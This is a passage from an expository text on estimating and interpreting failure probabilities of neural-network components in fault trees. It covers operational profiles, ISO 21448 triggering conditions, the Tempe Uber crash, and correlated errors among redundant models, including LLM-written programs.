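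Their introductory case is a square filled with points, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. They estimate that points with different labels lie at least 0.004 apart, and cut the square into 62,500 cells of that width, so that each cell should contain only one true label. To estimate how often an input falls into each cell, they place a smooth hump on every recorded point and add up the humps. They then draw random points inside each cell, run the classifier on them and count the share it gets wrong. The last step combines the two:

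P(misclassification) = Σ P(input falls in cell i) × (share of cell i that the classifier gets wrong)

This method is Pai's sum, taken over small regions instead of single inputs. Zhao and colleagues applied it to three sets of points and two standard image datasets.

| Data | Error on the test set | Average error over cells | Probability of misclassification per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, introductory case | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
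| Points, sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense training data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The operational profile accounts for the difference between the last two columns. In the introductory case, the errors cluster near the border between the two labels, where many of the inputs also fall, so weighting the cells by use raises the figure from 0.30 to 0.49 per cent. With the digits, weighting cuts the figure to about a third of its unweighted value, which suggests that few inputs fall in the fragile regions.

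The gap between the test error and the final estimate is harder to accept. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the test set represents actual use, its error rate estimates the same quantity, but for the sparse points the two differ by a factor of almost ten. They attribute this to the robustness of classifiers trained on such simple data. Their treatment of empty cells may also contribute. Where no recorded point supplies the true label, they choose it by a vote of the classifier's own predictions. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, they therefore treat its wrong label as the true one and count no errors there. They admit that this is a strong assumption if the network does very badly in some regions, which are the ones an accident investigator would most like to find.

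For the photographs, by contrast, the estimate is 23.4 per cent, almost three times the test error. The method counts failures on slightly altered copies of the images and assumes that all small alterations are equally likely. The estimate is too high if the camera in service never produces most of these alterations, but if it does produce them, the test error is too low.

The method is also harder to apply to images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Zhao and colleagues used a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 values and examined only the most frequently visited cells, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. At the computing times they report, processing these cells one by one takes about 20 hours for the digits and 43 hours for the photographs. They give confidence bounds for the points but not for either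 image collection. The bounds match the published table only if its "variance" column contains standard deviations. If the entries are variances, the upper bound in the introductory case is 0.88 per cent instead of 0.49 per cent.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed the method further and connected it to a fault tree in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They sample regions at random, which gives a confidence bound for images as well, although the bound ignores uncertainty in the operational profile and in each region's error rate. Their main case is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other structures. One top event is the loss of a safe distance to such a structure, and one basic event below it is that the vehicle's detector misclassifies an object. The probability assigned to that basic event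 is the detector's probability of misclassification per input.

Dong and colleagues stress that only dangerous errors belong in the fault tree. Reading a red light as green can cause a collision, while reading a green light as red causes a delay, and a single error rate counts both. They could not say what failure probability would be low enough for the vehicle. They suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but note that the data may be lacking. Their definition assumes that successive inputs are independent, so the estimate could replace Pai's miss rate per image but would not show how the misses cluster.

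### Failures too rare to measure

The braking system has a lenient target because pilots can back it up. Stricter targets soon become impractical to demonstrate by failure-free testing. For 95 per cent confidence, the number of trials without a failure has to be about three divided by the claimed probability, so a claim of one failure in a million takes about three million trials. For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Demonstrating that would take about three billion failure-free hours, which is 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, or 340 years for a thousand.

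In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, both concluded that testing cannot demonstrate failure rates this low for hand-written software. The limit is no looser for neural networks, and retraining makes it tighter. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different model even from an unchanged training set, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. A developer who retrains every month has only a month to collect trials of each model, unless she can show that trials of earlier models still count. Adding a second network helps only to the extent that the two fail on different inputs.

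A failure probability of 10⁻⁷ for a network in a fault tree is therefore a target, a guess, or a product of other probabilities for events that somebody assumed were independent. An investigator who inherits the tree should find out which it is.

### What the number means after an accident

Suppose an aircraft has passed a No Entry sign without an alert, and nobody has yet recovered the images. The tree has two possible causes, a network that missed the sign and a hardware fault with a probability of 0.001 per taxi operation. If the investigator uses 0.0002 as the network's probability, the chance that the network was the cause is about 17 per cent, so she checks the hardware first. But 0.0002 is only what the designers required. If low sun makes the network miss one sign in a hundred, as in the table above, that chance rises to 91 per cent, and she would check the network first.

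Recovering the twelve images removes the need for either figure. She can run them through the same version of the software, with the same preprocessing, and the network will miss the sign again or it will not. For this input, the failure probability is 1 or 0. It makes no sense to say that the accident was unlikely because the network fails only once in 5,000 times, since on that sequence of images it fails every time. (A language model that draws its words at random is different. If it gives the harmful answer in 7 of 100 reruns, then about 0.07 is its failure probability for that very input.)

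The number still helps estimate how soon the failure will happen again. That depends on the size of the region of similar inputs where the network fails and how often aircraft enter it. A term in the cell method's sum has the same form, so the investigator can vary the recovered images to find out how far the failure extends, then look up in operating records how often such conditions occur. If low sun behind a sign is common at one airport in winter, the failure may recur far sooner there than the fleet average suggests.

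She can also check the designers' claim against experience. If the true miss rate is 0.0002, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 signs is about 18 per cent, so a single accident is only weak evidence against the claim. The chance of three misses in 1,000 independent encounters is about 0.1 per cent, so if she saw three, she should conclude that the claim was wrong or that conditions have changed.

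Pai notes that the miss rate stays constant only as long as the distribution of inputs does, and that any stated probability should apply to a period in which engineers expect it to be stable. Inputs change when airports repaint signs, cameras age, or airlines open routes to places with more fog. Under the six-out-of-twelve rule, a change in the miss rate per image produces a proportionally larger change in the share of missed signs. If the miss rate per image rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the binomial formula puts the share of missed signs at 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is thirteen times the earlier figure and more than three times the target, even if misses are independent.

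Zhao and colleagues suggest re-estimating the operational profile from the inputs the system receives in use, and adding a detector for sudden changes. Re-estimating the profile needs no labels, because the profile describes only which inputs arrive, not whether the network gets them right. If the operator has kept a record of the profile, the investigator can recalculate the failure probability for the weeks before the accident. Without that record, the probability in the tree reflects the conditions in which the test data were collected, which may have been years earlier and at another airport.

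## Performance insufficiencies and triggering conditions in automated driving

Low sun behind a No Entry sign can make an aircraft's neural network miss the sign, even though the camera and computer are undamaged. The car industry met the same problem when it began selling cars that brake and steer themselves. Its existing safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a radar that stops working or a program that departs from its specification. It contains much less about detectors that work as built but still overlook a pedestrian, so the industry wrote another standard, ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality*.

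### Harm when nothing is broken

Under ISO 21448, harm can start from either of two weaknesses. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) illustrates both with an object detector. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or mistake in the designers' requirements, such as a required detection range that is too short for the roads where the car will drive. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on what a component can do, as when a detector misses too many of the obstacles in front of it.

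Either weakness can go unnoticed for years. A *triggering condition* is a combination of circumstances in the scene that activates it, so that the component gives a dangerously wrong output. This leads to *hazardous behaviour* of the vehicle, such as a failure to brake. People get hurt only if there is also something to hit and nobody steps in:

insufficiency + triggering condition → wrong output → hazardous behaviour → collision, unless somebody prevents it

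*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a car whose radar has a field of view too narrow for bends. The weakness does no harm until the car approaches a slower vehicle on a curved road and the radar detects that vehicle late.

An investigator needs both ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, and ISO 26262. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) starts from 103 scenarios that could lead to a hazard and finds that only 55 could involve a triggering condition. The others were mainly faults in control units and communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers.

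### The probability moves to the road

A conventional fault tree would have a leaf labelled "radar failed" with a failure rate. Under ISO 21448, the analyst replaces that leaf with an AND gate joining "the radar's view is too narrow for bends" and "there is a slower vehicle ahead on a bend". Every car of this model has the narrow view on every trip, so the first event has a probability of 1. The probability of late detection therefore depends on how often the car meets slower vehicles on bends. If a commuter meets one every 10,000 kilometres and a driver in the mountains meets one every 50, the mountain driver's identical radar detects slower vehicles late 200 times as often per kilometre.

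Analysts usually find a minimal cut set with two events reassuring, because both must occur to cause the failure. When the two are a performance insufficiency and a triggering condition, the insufficiency is always present, so the pair gives no more protection than a single event.

For a neural network, the AND gate is a simplification, because fog makes a miss more likely but not certain. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore use a weighted sum like that of Zhao and colleagues, but they sum over sets of road conditions instead of cells and weight each set by how often the car meets it.

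A failure rate assigned to the component alone can be badly wrong. Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, start from a published test of a pedestrian detector that combined a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The detector was 99.16 per cent accurate over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds. They treat this accuracy as the probability of getting through the 267 seconds without a failure, and arrive at 0.114 failures per hour. But if 0.84 per cent of the frames were wrong, the detector made about 67 errors in that time, or roughly 900 per hour. Neither figure measures how many of the errors would have endangered anybody. Richter and colleagues are themselves wary of published figures. They found that an earlier fault tree for automated vehicles took its failure probability for radar from a 1954 publication.

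### Error patterns as nodes in the tree

The car can usually make up for one missed frame by braking a little harder afterwards, so the risk depends on how many frames the detector misses during an approach, and when. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore put patterns of errors over time into the fault tree in place of single failures. They call their error model STEAM and their method for deriving the patterns MoSAFE.

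In the worked example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. If it braked gently, at 1 m/s², it would stop after 15 seconds, five metres short of the vehicle. But its braking is interrupted, and in the worst case it accelerates at 1 m/s² during the interruption. Afterwards it brakes as hard as necessary, up to 8 m/s². Several interruptions are never worse than one well-timed interruption of the same total length, so the analysis only needs to find the shortest single interruption that leads to a collision, which is 1.97 seconds. An interruption longer than 3.57 seconds can lead to an impact in the highest of four severity classes.

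Solving the equations shows that the 1.97-second interruption would have to begin near the end of the approach, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about 8 m from the other vehicle. An interruption of the same length at the start of the approach would only raise the braking needed from 1 to about 1.4 m/s².

Czarnecki and Kuwajima divide the 15 seconds into 150 steps. With fewer than 19 interrupted steps, no collision can result, so the top event of the tree is "braking interrupted in at least 19 of 150 steps". From there they work backwards, asking for each component which errors at its input would produce the errors at its output:

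1. The planner decides when to brake. It interrupts the braking whenever the tracker reports no vehicle ahead, so the node below the top event is "no vehicle reported in at least 19 of 150 steps".
2. The tracker links detections from frame to frame and bridges short gaps, so some sequences of 19 missed frames do no harm. Listing exactly which ones do is difficult. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use the broader condition "at least 19 missed frames out of 150", which covers every dangerous sequence and some harmless ones.
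3. The detector is a neural network, and the derivation stops there because nobody can write down which images it will miss. Engineers instead run it on recordings made in different weather, on different roads and with different vehicles ahead, and estimate how often the whole pattern occurs in each.

The assumption that misses in successive frames are independent undermined Pai's figure for the No Entry sign. Counting whole patterns in real sequences makes that assumption unnecessary.

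Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the analysis on a complete set of driving software in a simulator. With that car's parameters, the model predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe. They then suppressed 23 to 27 consecutive detections at the worst moment, with 100 runs for each number. No run with 23 missed frames ended in a collision, but 17 per cent of those with 24 and all of those with 27 did. The prediction was too cautious mainly because it was based on the car accelerating as hard as it could. A hundred runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision risk of up to about 3 per cent, so they don't prove that 23 missed frames are safe.

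The simulated approach lasted 56 frames, so the failure to prevent is the detector missing 24 or more of them. Scattered misses would almost never add up to that many, so most of the risk, as with the No Entry sign, would come from rare scenes that make the detector miss many frames together.

If the log from a crash contains fewer missed frames than the model's limit, missed detections do not explain the collision, provided that the model fits the car and the scenario. If it contains more, missed detections may explain the collision, but the tracker may also have kept track of the object despite them.

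Part of the method requires signals that people can interpret, such as a distance or "no object". Czarnecki and Kuwajima concede that this part does not apply to driving systems made up mainly of neural networks, which exchange numbers that people cannot interpret.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by an experimental Uber driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no mechanical defect that could have contributed, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

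The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then tracked her until the crash, but it kept changing her classification.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the next lane |
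| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking towards the SUV's lane. It also predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then withheld braking for one second, a delay that Uber had introduced because of false alarms. By then the system could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit her at 39 mph. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked down for about five of the last six seconds.

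| Finding | Category |
|---|---|
| The software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road | Insufficiency of specification |
| It discarded an object's track when the classification changed | Insufficiency of specification |
| It never classified the woman as a pedestrian | Performance insufficiency |
| It withheld braking for one second and would not brake hard merely to soften a collision | Insufficiency of specification |
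| A person pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk | Triggering condition |
| Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking were off while Uber's system was driving | Disabled safeguard |
| The operator was not watching the road | Safeguard that did not work |

The misclassification is hard to categorize. The NTSB writes that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, which would make this a specification problem too. But its description of the design says only that the software assigned no explicit goal to such pedestrians. It adds that the software could still predict a crossing from their speed, as long as it continuously classified them as pedestrians. On that description, the unstable classification was a separate weakness, and a new rule about jaywalkers might not have been enough to save her.

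Most of the findings in the table were true on every trip. The pedestrian's presence and the operator's attention varied, and the operator was often inattentive. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time that the SUV was moving on public roads that evening.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors, and criticised the company's 2017 decision to put one operator in each car instead of two. ISO 21448 has the term *reasonably foreseeable misuse* for use that the manufacturer did not intend, which could cover the operator's use of her phone. The chain from insufficiency to collision has no step for the company's decisions, although they explain several of the insufficiencies.

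### Telling a trigger from a coincidence

After a crash, an investigator can call almost anything in the scene the triggering condition. In the Tempe crash, it was dark, and the woman wore a dark coat. Her bicycle had no side reflectors, one of six nearby street lamps was out, and a brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath. Because the software failed in this scene, any of these features could be the triggering condition, and the investigator can always word a performance insufficiency to match, such as "poor performance on bicycles without side reflectors". Such an explanation has little value until somebody tests it.

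The best test changes one feature and keeps the rest the same. Four days after the crash, Tempe police drove the same SUV towards an officer who stood near the crash site at the same time of night, in similar clothes and with a bicycle. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away, so darkness does not explain why the operator saw the woman too late. The street lamp was probably a coincidence, as NTSB investigators found that the lighting was sufficient for a driver to see the woman cross. Darkness may still have contributed to the software's misclassification. Radar and lidar do not need daylight, and they detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software also used cameras to classify objects, and she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact.

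A simple calculation suggests that without the one-second braking delay, and with everything else unchanged, Uber's SUV would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 mph. When the system recognized the emergency, only 1.2 seconds were left before impact. It could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its limit of 7 m/s². The delay made the impact worse, but the braking limits and the late recognition made it unavoidable for the software.

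The evidence about the disabled safeguard is stronger. Volvo simulated its own automatic braking with 20 variations of the woman's path and speed. The SUV avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the SUV was travelling at about 43.5 mph when the brakes would have come on, slightly above the 43 mph design limit of Volvo's pedestrian function.

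Uber also reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. By then Uber had changed the software to assign jaywalkers the goal of crossing the road, keep an object's tracking history when it was reclassified, brake without the earlier delay and build up braking faster. The rerun shows that these changes together would have prevented the crash. Uber would have had to reverse them one at a time to find out which were necessary.

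Uneventful trips can also help identify the triggering condition. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, so a pedestrian away from a crosswalk was not enough to cause a crash. Either the trigger was narrower, perhaps a person pushing a bicycle, or alert operators had been braking in time. An investigator could decide between these explanations by comparing recordings of earlier crossings, with and without bicycles, to see how often the classification changed and whether the operator or the automated system braked.

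With enough recordings, an investigator can test possible triggering conditions statistically. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) take triggering conditions proposed by experts, model them in a Bayesian network and check them with hypothesis tests. Testing a long list of candidates can produce false findings. If an investigator tests 20 irrelevant and mutually independent features at the usual 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look significant. If the crash itself suggested a feature, she should therefore test that feature on other recordings.

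Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that engineers need to identify triggering conditions. A network may miss an object because of its surroundings, or because of image noise that nobody can describe, and it may be impossible to produce an image in which only the suspected trigger has changed. They argue that measuring error rates under each set of road conditions is enough to show that a car is safe. That is reasonable before release, when the question is how often the car will fail. But an investigator has to recommend a change that will prevent the next crash, and she can't work out what to change from an error rate. She has the recorded input from one real failure, which she can vary piece by piece even if she can never describe the trigger.

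### Causes behind the insufficiency

The ISO 21448 analysis ends with a limit on how often a network may produce a dangerous pattern of errors. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers how to build a network that stays within that limit. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, it gives guidance on the network's safety requirements, the quality and completeness of its data, and measures to control its failures.

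*Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues at the self-driving-truck company Torc Robotics and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland, points out that ISO 21448 also calls for an analysis of the training process but does not prescribe a technique for it. The paper borrows one from manufacturing, *process failure mode and effects analysis*. It divides the development of a network into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model, and lists possible failures and remedies for each. At the first step, for example, engineers may request too little data, or request it so late that the seasons have changed by the time anybody collects it. Teams rank the failures by multiplying expert scores, as Mercolli and colleagues did for the hospital model.

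An investigator can use the list to look for the origin of an insufficiency. In the Tempe case, she could ask whether anybody at Uber had requested recordings of people pushing bicycles across a road. If nobody had, the gap might explain the unstable classification. To test this, she could have the classifier retrained on such recordings, then run the sensor data from 18 March through both versions. If the new version still switched between "vehicle" and "bicycle", she would have to look for another cause.

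## Redundant models that fail on the same inputs

If a network misses pedestrians, developers can retrain it, or they can add a second network and have the car brake when either one reports a person. With two networks, the fault tree has an AND gate over the two misses. If each network misses one pedestrian in a hundred, multiplying the two rates gives one in ten thousand, which would be hard to reach by improving a single network.

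### What multiplying assumes

As with the two pumps in the water supply, multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Analysts often assume independence because developers built the two parts separately. In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) put an AND gate over an object detector and a monitor that flags images unlike the training data. They treat the errors of the detector and monitor as independent, provided both finish in time, because the monitor is trained separately.

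Reliability engineers call the failure of several parts from one shared cause a *common-cause failure*. Their simplest correction for it is the *beta factor*, β, the fraction of each part's failures that also take out its partner. For two parts with the same failure probability p:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, shared failures contribute 0.001 and independent failures that happen to coincide contribute 0.000081. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻³, about eleven times the 10⁻⁴ obtained by multiplying the two networks' failure probabilities. A third network would hardly help, because the shared 0.001 would remain. In the fault tree, the analyst adds the shared cause as a separate basic event and joins it to the AND gate through an OR gate. The shared cause then forms a minimal cut set by itself, even though the system has two networks.

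For hardware, engineers commonly set β at a few per cent, up to about ten. Researchers who study networks usually report a correlation coefficient, ρ, which is 0 if two networks' errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same inputs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the corresponding formula:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

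For p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this also comes to about 1.1 × 10⁻³. When failures are rare, a measured correlation can therefore replace β.

Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate how much testing independence would save. In their most favourable case, a developer needs 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver by their chosen margin. If the car has two independent networks and the developer tests each separately, 52 million images are enough. At a correlation of only 0.01, the number rises to 37 billion.

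### Inputs that are hard for everybody

Two teams that never speak to each other can still produce programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They define a *difficulty function* θ(x), the probability that a program picked at random from all those that developers might have written fails on input x. Two programs picked independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives:

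P(both fail) = mean of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and an average pair of models fails together with probability greater than p².

*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the argument to teams that work by different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function. The covariance of the two functions then replaces the variance. Covariance can be negative, which happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two programs built by such methods fail together less often than independent programs would.

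Suppose that each network misses one pedestrian in a hundred on average. One scene in a hundred is hard for that network, and it misses the pedestrian in half of those scenes and in about 0.5 per cent of the others.

| Which scenes are hard | Share of pedestrians that both miss |
|---|---|
| All scenes are equally hard | 0.0001 |
| The same scenes are hard for both | 0.0025 |
| Different scenes are hard for each | 0.00008 |

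If low sun is hard for both networks, the pair misses 25 times as many pedestrians as the product of their miss rates predicts. The pair misses slightly fewer than that product predicts if low sun is hard for one network and fog is hard for the other. So a designer gains more from a second sensor with different weaknesses than from a second team.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 trial cases and then ran on a million random ones. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of these cases, about ten times as many as independence predicts. Follow-up work by the same team traced most of the joint failures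 to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

### Networks trained apart

An obvious way to avoid shared mistakes between neural networks is to train them on different data. Gottschalk and colleagues tried this with small networks that classify handwritten letters or photographs of ten kinds of object. For each pair of networks, they varied the training data, the architecture and the method of setting the initial weights.

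| Training data of the two networks | Error correlation, letters | Error correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| No images in common | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Training on separate data helped a little. The letter networks trained on separate images were each wrong about 10 per cent of the time. By the formula above, both are wrong on about 6.5 per cent of letters, compared with 1.1 per cent if their errors were independent. When the first network misreads a letter, the second misreads it too more than 60 per cent of the time.

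Some letters are badly written, and under the difficulty argument, both networks should fail on those. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. Even in the most uncertain group, the errors of separately trained networks had a correlation of about 0.25, so this measure of difficulty does not account for all of the dependence.

They also changed the training to penalise each network for repeating the other's mistakes. A heavy penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from 91 to about 72 per cent. A light penalty left the correlation near 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer by almost one percentage point from 93.5 per cent.

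These are toy tasks with high error rates, so the correlation of 0.58 should not be used in a fault tree for a car. The results still undermine the argument that separate training makes errors independent. An analyst could test whether two particular networks are independent, but this saves no testing. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the correlation is below 0.01 takes about 38,000 test images. If each network fails on one image in a hundred, showing directly that both fail on fewer than one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 images, provided the two never fail on the same image during the test.

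### Programs written by language models

Language models have made Knight and Leveson's experiment quick to repeat, since a developer can now generate dozens of versions of a program in an afternoon. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents. These are language models that write, run and correct code over many steps. The researchers combined five agent systems and 23 models with three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 trial cases.

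On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs made no mistakes. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from two of the specification's fifteen conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that covers them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

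Ron and colleagues still conclude that redundancy is worth having. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while trios deciding by majority vote averaged 131 across all 17,296 possible combinations. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, so most of the improvement comes from outvoting that one program. The rest of the figures are almost exactly what we would expect if 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Any trio containing at least two of those 18 would fail on all 419, which is the most failures any trio had.

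The missile program is only one task, but Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 224 programming-contest problems with twelve mostly small or older models and five languages in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. On ordinary inputs, 65.9 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, 71.8 per cent did.

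Their calculation of chance treats all the tests within each group as equally hard. The excess therefore includes the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, and doesn't show that the models learned the same mistakes from the same source. The cause of the excess makes no difference to the reliability of a vote. Voting among three programs gave 43 per cent of the improvement that would be expected if their failures were independent, and voting among five gave 44 per cent. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27 and 24 per cent. Changing the wording of the prompt had almost no effect.

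### Wrong together, or wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

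The 60 per cent figure from Helm is the probability that two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It determines whether a system that compares the answers will detect the error. It is not a beta factor, and the calculation for an AND gate uses a different quantity, the probability that both models are wrong. Suppose that two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions. The first two rows of the table are invented extremes, and the third is a real pair from Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3.

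| Pair | Both wrong | Same answer when both are wrong | Errors that a comparison misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors coincide only by chance, answers always match | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Errors always coincide, answers never match | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 | about 22% | 99.87% | about 22% |

Which column to use depends on the top event. If the top event is "neither model gave the correct answer", the analyst needs the first column of percentages. If it is "the system acted on a wrong answer", and the system stops and calls a person whenever the models disagree, the analyst needs the last column. The two percentages would be equal for detectors that report only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", because two detectors that both miss a pedestrian have given the same answer.

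Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more than weak ones did, even across companies. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, because the leaderboard records a shared error when two good models both give the correct answer but the key is wrong. Any agreement that key errors don't explain makes two of the best available models less useful as checks on each other.

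Choosing a model from a different company may not prevent shared failures, so a designer needs another way to choose the second model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Two models' answers share patterns if a compression program can store them together in much less space than separately. Tieman and Markou adjusted for how often each character occurs, then checked whether pairs with fewer shared patterns also shared fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks.

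More different pairs shared fewer errors on all ten, but the relationship is weak. The average rank correlation was −0.22 after allowing for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The excess of shared errors roughly halved, from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, on a scale where 0 is chance. The method could help a designer shortlist partners, but it cannot provide the joint failure probability that an AND gate needs, because the measure of shared error counts only cases where both models give the same wrong answer.

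### The case for redundancy

A second channel can still be useful when its failures are positively correlated with the first's. Machida, in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, replaces the assumption of independence with two quantities that an engineer could measure. One is the overlap between the models' errors, defined as the fraction of the inputs the better model gets wrong that the other model also gets wrong. The other is the probability that a model that fails on one view of a scene also fails on a second view, such as one from another camera.

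Suppose each model is wrong 20 per cent of the time, each also fails on half the inputs the other fails on, and a model that fails on one view fails on a second view 40 per cent of the time. Two models looking at one image are both wrong in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent of cases. One model looking at two images is wrong on both in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 per cent. Machida's derivation gives 5.5 per cent for two models with a view each, against 4 per cent if their failures were independent. (A simplified formula at the end of the same paper gives 6 per cent, but it does not follow from the derivation.) The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a second view the first model would have got right is an ordinary input for the second model, although fog in front of one camera is usually in front of the other too.

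Gottschalk and colleagues found evidence that giving redundant networks different views helps. When five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, their average error correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that all saw the same image of a letter. With the shared image, a single network was wrong about 9 per cent of the time and all five were wrong together about 4 per cent of the time. With separate angles, a single network was wrong about 25 per cent of the time, but all five failed together on only 3 per cent of inputs. If their errors had been independent, all five would have failed together on 0.1 per cent. Five angles on a synthetic digit are a crude substitute for a camera, a radar and a lidar, and physically different sensors may do better.

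Using a different kind of algorithm may also help. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 photographs. Two convolutional networks, the usual type for images, made highly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of other kinds of model. The researchers had not tuned the models for accuracy, so better models might share more errors.

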